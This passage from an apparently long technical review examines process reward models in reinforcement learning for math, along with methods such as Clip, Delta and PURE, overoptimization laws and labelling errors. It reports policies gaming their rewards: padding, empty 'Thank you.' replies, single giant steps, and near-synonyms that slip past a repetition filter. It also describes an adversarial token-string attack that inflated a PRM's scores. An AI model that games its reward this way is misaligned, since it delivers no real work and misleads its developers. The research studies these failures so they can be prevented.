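| 2 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 0 | −1.40 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 (the mistake) | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 | −1.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.60 | −0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Clip lowers the returns of the two correct opening steps because of the errors after them. Delta gives the good steps higher returns than the bad one. If the policy inserted six filler steps, each scored 0.9, before step 4, the mistake's summed return would rise from 0.40 to 5.80, while its Delta return would stay at 0.10.

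Delta relies on the same kind of cancellation as potential-based shaping, an older technique for adding rewards without changing which policy is best. Over a whole solution, the Delta rewards add up to the first step's score, so nothing the policy writes later can change the total. Later steps still get a training signal, but only because the algorithm credits each step with the rewards from that step onward and ignores the earlier ones. Delta subtracts step $k+1$'s score from step $k$'s reward, so the subtraction does not count against step $k+1$.

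Delta also leaves a small incentive to delay finishing. A filler step scoring 0.9 has a return of 0.9 plus any success reward, while the final step has only the success reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because a filler step's clipped score is at most zero.

Gao and colleagues obtained their best greedy result from the combination, as the MATH accuracies for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show:

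| Reward used in training | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Success only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Success + learned outcome score | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Success + summed PRM scores (after one pass) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Success + PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Success + PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Success + PRM with Clip and Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

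The repairs had a large effect, since they prevented the collapse, but adding the PRM to the success reward then raised accuracy by only 0.86 percentage points with greedy decoding and 1.15 with sampling. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five more models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding the PRM changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with five models gaining. All six gained with random sampling, by 0.41 to 1.84 points. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point. Gao and colleagues give one figure per method and no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

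The learned outcome score made almost no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that it adds no information when the true result is already available during training.

### PURE: the return as a minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, went further and abandoned the sum. They noticed a mismatch between the two uses of PRMs. In best-of-$N$ selection, researchers often rate a solution by its lowest step score, whereas in training they add the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training too. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return of step $t$ is

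$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w\end{cases}$$

PURE gives every step up to and including the worst one a return equal to the worst step's score, and gives later steps a return of 0. Its PRM can give negative scores, so suppose it rates the four steps of answer B at 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.2. Summation gives returns of 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.2. Adding six filler steps rated 0.9 to the end would raise all four returns by 5.4, giving the mistaken third step a return of 4.9. Under PURE, the four returns are −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0, with or without the filler.

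To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues keep the sum and change what goes into it. They multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step, and the ordinary sum of the $r_i^{*}$ approaches the lowest step score. The paper uses $T = 0.1$, which gives the −0.7 step in the example more than 99.9% of the weight.

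Cheng and colleagues show the difference with a nine-step solution from their own training. The first three steps only plan the work, and they score 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The first calculation step scores 0.90, but the solution then goes wrong, and four of the last five steps have negative scores. Before any baseline is subtracted, summation gives the three planning steps returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and every later step a negative return. Training on these returns would teach the policy to plan and never calculate. The weighted version, with $T = 1$ here, gives all nine steps negative returns, from −0.14 for the first step to −0.32 for the first mistake.

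Taking the minimum gives up some of the credit assignment that made step scores attractive. In answer B, steps 1 and 2 are correct but receive the same penalty as the faulty step 3, much as they would under an outcome reward. Cheng and colleagues present this resemblance to outcome rewards as an advantage. PURE still improves on a plain outcome reward in that it doesn't penalise the steps after the worst one, and it works on problems without known answers.

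For the main experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each model learned from the PRM alone, verifiable rewards alone, or the PRM plus verifiable rewards on a random tenth of the problems.

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum step score instead of the sum, training was still stable after 200 updates, with or without the verifiable rewards. Because these runs used the same PRM but combined its scores differently, they are strong evidence that summation caused the early collapse.

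Using the minimum did not end reward hacking, however. In the PRM-only run, accuracy measured against known answers fell sharply at update 270 while the PRM's reward rose. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every PRM-only experiment and call it inevitable with this kind of PRM. The run with known answers for a tenth of the problems stayed stable. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, fairly presents PURE's minimum as a solution to the bias that summation creates, but PURE still needed some known answers to remain stable.

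### Three hacks and a sudden collapse

Cheng and colleagues describe three forms of hacking, each with a different cause.

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, the policy learned to write planning steps without solving the problem. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use. In the last step, it wrote that the results should now be combined into a numerical value, but it never gave one. The PRM rated planning steps highly, so the policy could earn a high total reward by writing nothing else.

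In another version, the policy wrote its whole solution as one step because the baseline subtracted the other answers' average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.1, the baseline subtracts 1.0 from a ten-step solution but only 0.1 from a one-step solution, even when the PRM gives both the same overall score. The software split steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped leaving them. One such answer gives the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 as $\sqrt{545}$, when the correct length is 30. Without separate steps, the PRM could not mark where the error was. Cheng and colleagues removed this incentive by computing the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual number of steps.

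The most common hack in PRM-only training was an empty or irrelevant reply, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." The PRM scores each step without access to later ones, so a harmless opening line gets a good score. If the reply ends there, the PRM has no later step at which to penalize the missing solution. Using the minimum step score as the reward may encourage this hack, because an extra step can lower the minimum but cannot raise it, whereas under summation it can increase the total. The safest solution under the minimum therefore has almost no steps. Checking replies against known answers fixes this directly, because "Thank you." never matches the right number.

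Training could still collapse when it included verifiable rewards. This happened at update 365 when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. Wrong answers had been long and repetitive for some time without doing much harm. At update 361, answers that the checker marked correct also began to repeat text and reach the length limit. Accuracy fell sharply within five updates. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these "correct" answers caused the collapse, because the checker tested only the result and so rewarded the repetition too.

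The PRM did not stop the repetition either. Its training data contained no such patterns, and a repeated true statement is still true. Under PURE, filler that scores above the worst step leaves the return unchanged, so the method no longer rewards padding but does not penalize it. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program that looks for repeated strings of text to withhold reward from repetitive correct answers. The policy switched to near-synonyms, which the program could not detect, and training still collapsed.

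### How much PURE improved the results

The headline result of *Stop Summation* is an average of 53.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with the PRM and a tenth of the known answers. Verifiable rewards on all the problems gave 48.3%. Nearly all of this five-point lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23, which has 40 problems from a high-school competition. The combined method solved 33 of them and the verifiable-reward model 24. On AIME 2024 the combined method did slightly worse, at 20.0% against 23.3%. Leaving out AMC23 gives these averages over the other four benchmarks:

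| Starting model | Before training | Verifiable rewards only | PRM only | PRM + a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.5% | 45.3% | 45.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 41.0% | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9% | 37.0% | 37.9% | 40.4% |

The headline model's lead shrinks to less than one point. The nine extra AMC23 problems may reflect some real improvement, but the other benchmarks show little sign of it. The scores also come from a single greedy attempt per problem, using the best checkpoint saved during training. Picking the best checkpoint makes a lucky result more likely to appear in the table, and it means a run that later collapsed can still have a good score.

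The other two models are better evidence for PURE, since each keeps a lead of about three and a half points when AMC23 is excluded. That lead appears to depend on tuning, though. In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues vary the temperature for Qwen2.5-7B trained with both kinds of reward. At $T = 0.01$ and at $T = 1$, the five-benchmark average is 42.8%, below the 43.8% from verifiable rewards alone. At $T = 0.1$ the appendix lists 45.6%, while the main results list 47.6% for the combined method. The five scores behind the 45.6% are the same ones the main results give for the PRM-only model, so one of the two entries is presumably mislabelled.

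Cheng and colleagues also found that runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many updates as runs with verifiable rewards to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. This supports the original argument that step scores carry more information per sample. But they counted updates, not the computing power that DeepSeek complained about.

The results in the PRM-only column may be the most useful. Those models used no known answers in reinforcement learning, yet they did as well as or slightly better than models trained with known answers to every problem. Their performance depended on the 800,000 human labels used to train the PRM, and on stopping training before reward hacking began.

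### Padding without a sum

Other ways of combining step scores can also reward padding. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried several with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a PRM that writes out its judgement of each step. One reward gave 60% of the weight to the PRM's verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the fraction of steps it marked correct. The policy raised the fraction by splitting simple operations into trivial steps. On one problem, it used 19 steps at update 80 and 39 at update 270. If eight of ten steps are correct, the fraction is 0.8, and adding ten correct but trivial steps raises it to 0.9 without fixing either error.

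Dividing each step's reward by the number of steps had the opposite effect. The policy put entire solutions into a single step, which is PURE's giant-step problem again. Suppose one correct answer has a single step worth 1 and another has ten steps worth 0.1 each, so both total 1. The training method subtracts the average reward over all eleven steps, about 0.18, from every step. The one-step answer then totals +0.82 and the ten-step answer −0.82.

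*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the average PRM score only to choose which sampled answers to train on, and penalizes solutions with just one step or too many. The policy determines where its steps begin and end, so it can influence any reward that depends on the number of steps.

Padding also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. When the reward measured how many of the reviewers' points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques, since extra ones didn't lower the reward. A measure that also penalized unmatched points worked for longer, but the model eventually began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

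Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found excessive tool use with a method that doesn't sum step scores. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers over many turns, with another language model judging each turn. The method compared each turn's score only with scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, then added half of the result to the outcome advantage, so a longer attempt didn't give any one turn a larger total. The model made an average of 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 when it trained on outcomes alone. It ran out of its allowance before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3%, and its overall score was 0.334 instead of 0.413.

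A plausible explanation is that the judge gave high scores to turns spent inspecting footage and reflecting on it, since each looked good in isolation. No turn's score was lowered for using up the allowance. The outcome reward did account for this, but the process reward counteracted it throughout training. When Zhao and colleagues reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, the share of unfinished attempts dropped to 6.2% and the score rose to 0.447, higher than with outcome rewards alone.

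Multiplying the step scores should prevent padding, because multiplying by another number between 0 and 1 can never raise the product. *VeriGate* (2026) includes a run that used such a product as the only reward. The PRM reward rose quickly, but the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The policy wrote orderly, step-by-step solutions that the PRM rated highly, although at least one that the paper examines contains a basic reasoning error. The policy exploited flaws in the PRM's scoring of individual steps, which no rule for combining scores can correct.

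## Why can a scorer that picks good answers fail as a training target?

Every learned scorer makes some errors like these, but they often do little harm when it only chooses among finished answers. The PRM that Lightman and colleagues built picked well from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The policy that wrote those solutions had not been trained to raise the PRM's scores, so few of the solutions were likely to exploit its errors. Reinforcement learning against a PRM changes the policy, and so changes the answers that the PRM has to score.

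### How far each method moves the policy

Researchers measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence, measured in nats, is the average, over answers $y$ from the new policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times as likely each answer has become. If every answer the new policy writes is ten times as likely as before, the divergence is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

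For best-of-$N$ selection the divergence has a simple formula. Rank all the answers a policy might write by their score, and let $u$ be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The best of $N$ answers has density $Nu^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near the top. The average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/N$, so the divergence is

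$$\ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 1.2 nats for $N = 8$ and 5.9 nats for $N = 1{,}024$. Ties between scores can only lower it.

The density is never greater than $N$, so selection can't make any answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the policy. Suppose the policy writes a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the PRM gives it a perfect score. Best-of-8 returns that answer at most eight times in a million, and best-of-1,024 about once in a thousand.

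Training has no such limit, because each update starts where the last one ended. If every update made the worthless answer 10% more likely, its probability would rise from one in a million to near certainty in about 145 updates. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400. A policy that always gave the worthless answer would have a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the starting policy.

### The true score rises, then falls

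*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which DeepSeek cited for its claim about reward hacking, measured what happens as this pressure increases. The researchers needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimized a policy against each small scorer, by best-of-$N$ or by PPO, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

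The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small scorer's own score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. Both depend on the method and the scorer. Scorers that were larger or trained on more data did better. The team chose the best-of-$N$ formula from results up to $N = 1{,}000$, then used it to predict the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

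Picking from too many samples can therefore also give a worse answer. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, a scorer with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". From 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado sentence at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Results for single questions are noisy, and the answer picked from 30,000 samples scored well with both the scorer and the gold model, but the averages over many questions follow the curve.

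Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the scorer's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the scorer may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation for current methods: strong optimization drives the policy towards text that was rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. Random error also makes the real improvement smaller than the apparent one, because picking high scores partly means picking answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. But if quality and error are independent and normally distributed, random error alone would not make the gold score fall, because true quality would still rise with the score.

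The amount of KL divergence doesn't predict the amount of damage, though. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-$N$ did, but it needed more divergence to produce the same improvement and the same harm. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither score. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted the gold score against the small scorer's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak. Although the best-of-$N$ formula shows how little selection can change a policy's answers, it doesn't imply that training must go wrong after 6 nats. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had about the same effect as stopping early. The team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

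The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

More training data for the scorer helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true reward from a scorer trained on $M$ comparisons and a policy allowed to move $K$ nats. The gain grows roughly as

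$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, further optimization brings no gain and can do harm. Collecting ten times as many comparisons extends the useful range by only 2.3 nats. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score closely followed the square root of $\ln M$. Plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest scorer, but a straight line in $M$ fitted badly. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-$N$ up to 8,192 samples, about 8 nats, and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning. They did not train a policy, and their scorers judged whole answers. If PRMs behave similarly, making one safe to optimize against by labelling more steps would be expensive.

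PRMs also seem to misjudge unusual answers. In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a PRM and an outcome model to select among answers to MATH problems. As they drew more samples, the selection changed from a right answer to a wrong one increasingly often. The highest-scoring wrong answers were mostly rare, appearing fewer than five times among the samples for most questions. A majority vote ignores rare answers, and on easy questions it did better than either scorer. Reinforcement learning, however, can make a rare answer common if it has a high score.

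### How rollouts mislabel steps

Some of a PRM's errors come from its labels. A hard rollout label marks a step as correct if at least one completion, often out of eight, succeeds. Suppose the policy uses the full price for the children, and a completer corrects the mistake in 20% of its attempts. The chance that all eight completions fail is $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, so the wrong step is labeled "correct" 83% of the time.

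A stricter rule creates the opposite error. The table gives the chance that a lenient rule and a stricter one would each label a step "correct", assuming independent completions.

| Chance that one completion succeeds | Label needs 1 success in 8 | Label needs 4 successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | Below 0.1% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 64% |
| 80% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring four successes would catch the full-price mistake 94% of the time. But on a hard competition problem, a completer might succeed only 20% of the time after a correct step, and the stricter rule would almost always reject that step too. A wrong step in an easy problem and a correct step in a hard one can have the same success rate, so no threshold separates them.

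Soft labels avoid the threshold by using the success rate itself as the label. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues for them because they preserve uncertainty that a yes-or-no label discards. The full-price step would get 0.2, which is better than a confident "correct". But the sound step in the hard problem would also get 0.2, so the label still doesn't distinguish the two.

Methods that label steps with less compute can add to the problem. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM, which builds on Math-Shepherd, finds the first mistake by binary search instead of testing every step. If a flawed first half looks sound because one completion happened to reach the right answer, such a search moves on to the second half and misses the mistake.

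### What best-of-N does not measure

Alibaba's Qwen team ran into these problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and labelled every step by running eight completions from it. None of their early PRMs beat a majority vote at choosing among eight answers.

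They then compared three sources of labels by best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, and by F1 score on ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
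|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the PRMs in opposite orders. The best-of-8 differences are small and may be partly noise, but the ProcessBench differences are large. The PRM trained on human labels did better on ProcessBench with less than a third as many training samples, all on problems from MATH, and its lead over the PRM trained on rollout labels was greatest on the harder benchmarks. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, the rollout-trained PRM located the error in only 12% of flawed solutions and wrongly reported an error in 46% of sound ones. One would expect such false alarms if many correct steps in hard problems had been labeled "wrong".

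Best-of-8 counts only final answers, so a PRM that assesses steps poorly can still do well on it. Policies often reach the right answer through faulty steps, and the Qwen team found through manual checks that this happens more often on harder problems. A PRM gains a mark for accepting such a solution and may lose one for rejecting it. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. Zhang and colleagues averaged the PRMs' error detection rates on these solutions over the benchmark's four problem sets. Their PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data caught 3.8% of the errors, their PRM trained on human labels caught 38.2%, and seven PRMs from other groups caught between 10% and 28%.

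Several of these PRMs had in effect become outcome models. In four of them, the last step, which usually contains the answer, received the lowest score in the solution more than 40% of the time. When researchers rate a solution by its lowest step score or by the product of its step scores, the lowest score largely decides the rating. This method works for choosing among ordinary answers, but in training it would leave the policy free to write almost anything in the earlier steps.

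To remedy this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the rollouts and the language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, yet the resulting PRM did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. In these experiments, hard and soft labels performed similarly on the noisy data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. The most lenient threshold for counting a step as correct, one success in eight rollouts, worked best, and each stricter threshold did worse. Apparently, avoiding the rejection of correct steps in hard problems helped more than accepting wrong steps from which a rollout recovered by luck hurt.

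The released model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, where majority voting scored 66.2%. It was among the best open PRMs of its time, but it missed 46% of the errors in solutions with correct answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged they had not explored how best to use PRMs in reinforcement learning.

### Three ways to attack a PRM

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the Qwen PRM and two versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Skywork's scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, so the team used the last step's score as the reward for a whole solution. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

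They first had GPT-4o alter existing solutions or questions in eight ways and measured how the reward changed. A good PRM should give about the same score after the four alterations that changed only the wording, and a much lower one after the four that changed the mathematics. The table shows the average change in reward for the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

| Alteration | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
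|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Different order within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| An unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| A different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs almost ignored style, but they responded unevenly to bad mathematics. The Qwen PRM usually caught changed numbers and unfounded assumptions, but often accepted a solution to a different question. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork PRM reliably catches such mismatches and that the Qwen PRM mostly does not. That contrast is doubtful, because their averages show a larger penalty from the Qwen PRM.

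The team next attacked the PRMs deliberately. They used each PRM's gradients, which show how changes to the input would alter the score, to search for a string of up to 100 tokens, meaningful or not, that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems. Of the three PRMs, the attack succeeded only against the small Skywork PRM, where it raised the average reward from 0.24 to 0.95. The same string raised the rewards of eight flawed solutions to AIME 2025 problems from 0.31 to 0.92, so it was not specific to the solutions used in the search. The larger Skywork PRM's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.35 at most, and the Qwen PRM's reward fell from 0.66 to 0.44. A search that ends below its starting point has not worked properly, so the Qwen result is weak evidence that no such string exists.

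The last test used reinforcement learning (GRPO) to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, roughly one problem in thirty. With the Qwen PRM, the policy learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

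That sentence contains no error, so a PRM trained to find errors does not lower its score. The same weakness led policies to write "Thank you." in the PURE experiments. It would hardly matter in best-of-8 selection, because an ordinary policy almost never stops after its opening sentence. Policies thus learned to exploit this PRM fastest in training, even though it did best in the Qwen team's comparisons and resisted the token search.

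### Where the 43% figure comes from

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the policy trained on Skywork's scores had learned better mathematics or just a style that the PRM scored highly. They had the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematical content, then scored them again. Training had raised the policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472.

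Training had therefore raised the reward by $0.641 - 0.246 = 0.395$, and rephrasing removed $0.641 - 0.472 = 0.169$ of that gain. The paper attributes this share, $0.169 / 0.395$ or 43%, to style.

Much of the 57% of the gain that survived rephrasing may also be reward hacking. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so this part of the gain does not reflect better reasoning. Rephrasing also keeps a solution's structure, including any needless complexity that the PRM scores too highly. The 43% that disappeared could overstate the effect of wording, because a second model's rewriting might lower the score of any solution. Tiwari and colleagues could have tested this by also rephrasing the untrained policy's answers, but they do not report doing so.

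The figure is also surprising given their first test, in which rephrasing lowered the Skywork PRM's score by only 0.02 on average. After training, rephrasing lowered it by more than eight times as much. One explanation is that the first test used the 7-billion-parameter PRM, while the training used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had also been much easier to fool with optimized tokens. Another is that the first test rephrased ordinary solutions, whose wording had never been tuned to the PRM. Training can find phrases that a PRM overrates, and rephrasing then removes them. If the second explanation is right, a PRM can pass a test of its average sensitivity to style and still have stylistic weaknesses that a policy will find. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

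The low accuracy is weaker evidence against the PRM than it looks. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy could solve almost none of these problems before training, so it had little accuracy to lose. Rewarding correct answers might not have taught it much either, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. The runs do show that a PRM's score can climb to near its maximum without any progress on the task.

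Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs work as "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning. This fits the small Skywork PRM reasonably well, but not the Qwen PRM, whose scores fell by 0.85 on average when the numbers in the question no longer matched an equally fluent solution. The Qwen PRM failed in training because it checked steps for errors but not for progress.

### Two scorers with equal selection scores

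A policy that already solves many of its training problems makes a better test, because the damage from hacking is then visible. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained such policies with two PRMs that differed only in how they were made.

One was a conventional PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K. The other learned from the same solutions with the labels removed. In place of labels, it relied on the judgement of an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The method inserts a plus sign after every step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to those signs. For a first error at step $j$, the score is

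$$S(j) = \ln p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \ln p_t^{+}$$

Answer B to the ticket problem goes wrong at step 3. If the model gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90 to plus signs after the first two steps and 0.70 to a minus sign after step 3, this labeling scores −0.51. Marking all four steps correct, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60, scores −1.87, so an error at step 3 is more plausible. The method scores about thirteen solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. It then trains the PRM to choose the error positions with the highest joint score.

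The two PRMs selected answers about equally well. When choosing among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the conventional PRM averaged 60.0% over three benchmarks and the unsupervised one averaged 60.1%.

They behaved very differently in training. Gadetsky and colleagues ran each combination three times with PURE, for up to 532 updates. The table shows when reward hacking began with PRM rewards alone.

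| Policy | Conventional PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About update 30 | About update 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before update 50 | Not seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred updates | Not seen |

The policies also hacked the two PRMs in different ways. Policies trained on the conventional PRM learned to give empty or nearly empty answers, which earned a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B learned to write one correct opening step and stop. When asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7| = 3$, it wrote only that the equation splits into $2n-7 = 3$ and $2n-7 = -3$, and received a reward of 0.99.

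Training produced good results when it did not collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks after training on the unsupervised PRM alone, compared with 43.2% after training on verifiable rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the averages were 54.3% and 52.6%. The conventional PRM was also useful if training stopped in time. With it, the 1.5B model averaged 45.8% at the last checkpoint before the collapse.

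In the PURE experiments, known answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable. But when Gadetsky and colleagues added the same share of verifiable rewards to the conventional PRM, all three policies still hacked it. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the collapse came earlier in one run. Their PRM and some of their settings differed from PURE's, so a small share of known answers may protect only some PRMs.

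The unsupervised PRM differed from the conventional one in both its labels and its training procedure. To find out which mattered, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the conventional procedure, but on step labels from the unsupervised PRM. Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to give empty answers, but it hacked this PRM by writing a complete solution as one long step. The labels therefore seem to determine which kind of hack appears, though the test covered only one policy. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest that the conventional PRM may overfit to patterns in the human labels, but they have not identified those patterns.

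## Can step rewards be designed so that exploiting them does not pay?

Clip, Delta and PURE's minimum all target padding, but a policy trained on them can still find other exploits. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a more general result from reinforcement learning. It describes a form of extra reward that cannot change which policy is best, no matter how inaccurate that reward is.

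### Paying for changes in a score

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example of this problem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. Each move subtracts 1 point, reaching the goal adds 100, and each move in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. One move forward and one back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating them forever earns more than reaching the goal. If each move back also loses 3 points, the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

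Potential-based reward shaping generalizes this remedy. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. For a language model, the state $s$ is the question plus the steps written so far, and $\Phi(s)$ could be a PRM's estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer. A step $a$ that leads from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, nearly all training frameworks for language models set it to 1. The extra rewards over a solution of $T$ steps then cancel in pairs:

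$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\big) = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

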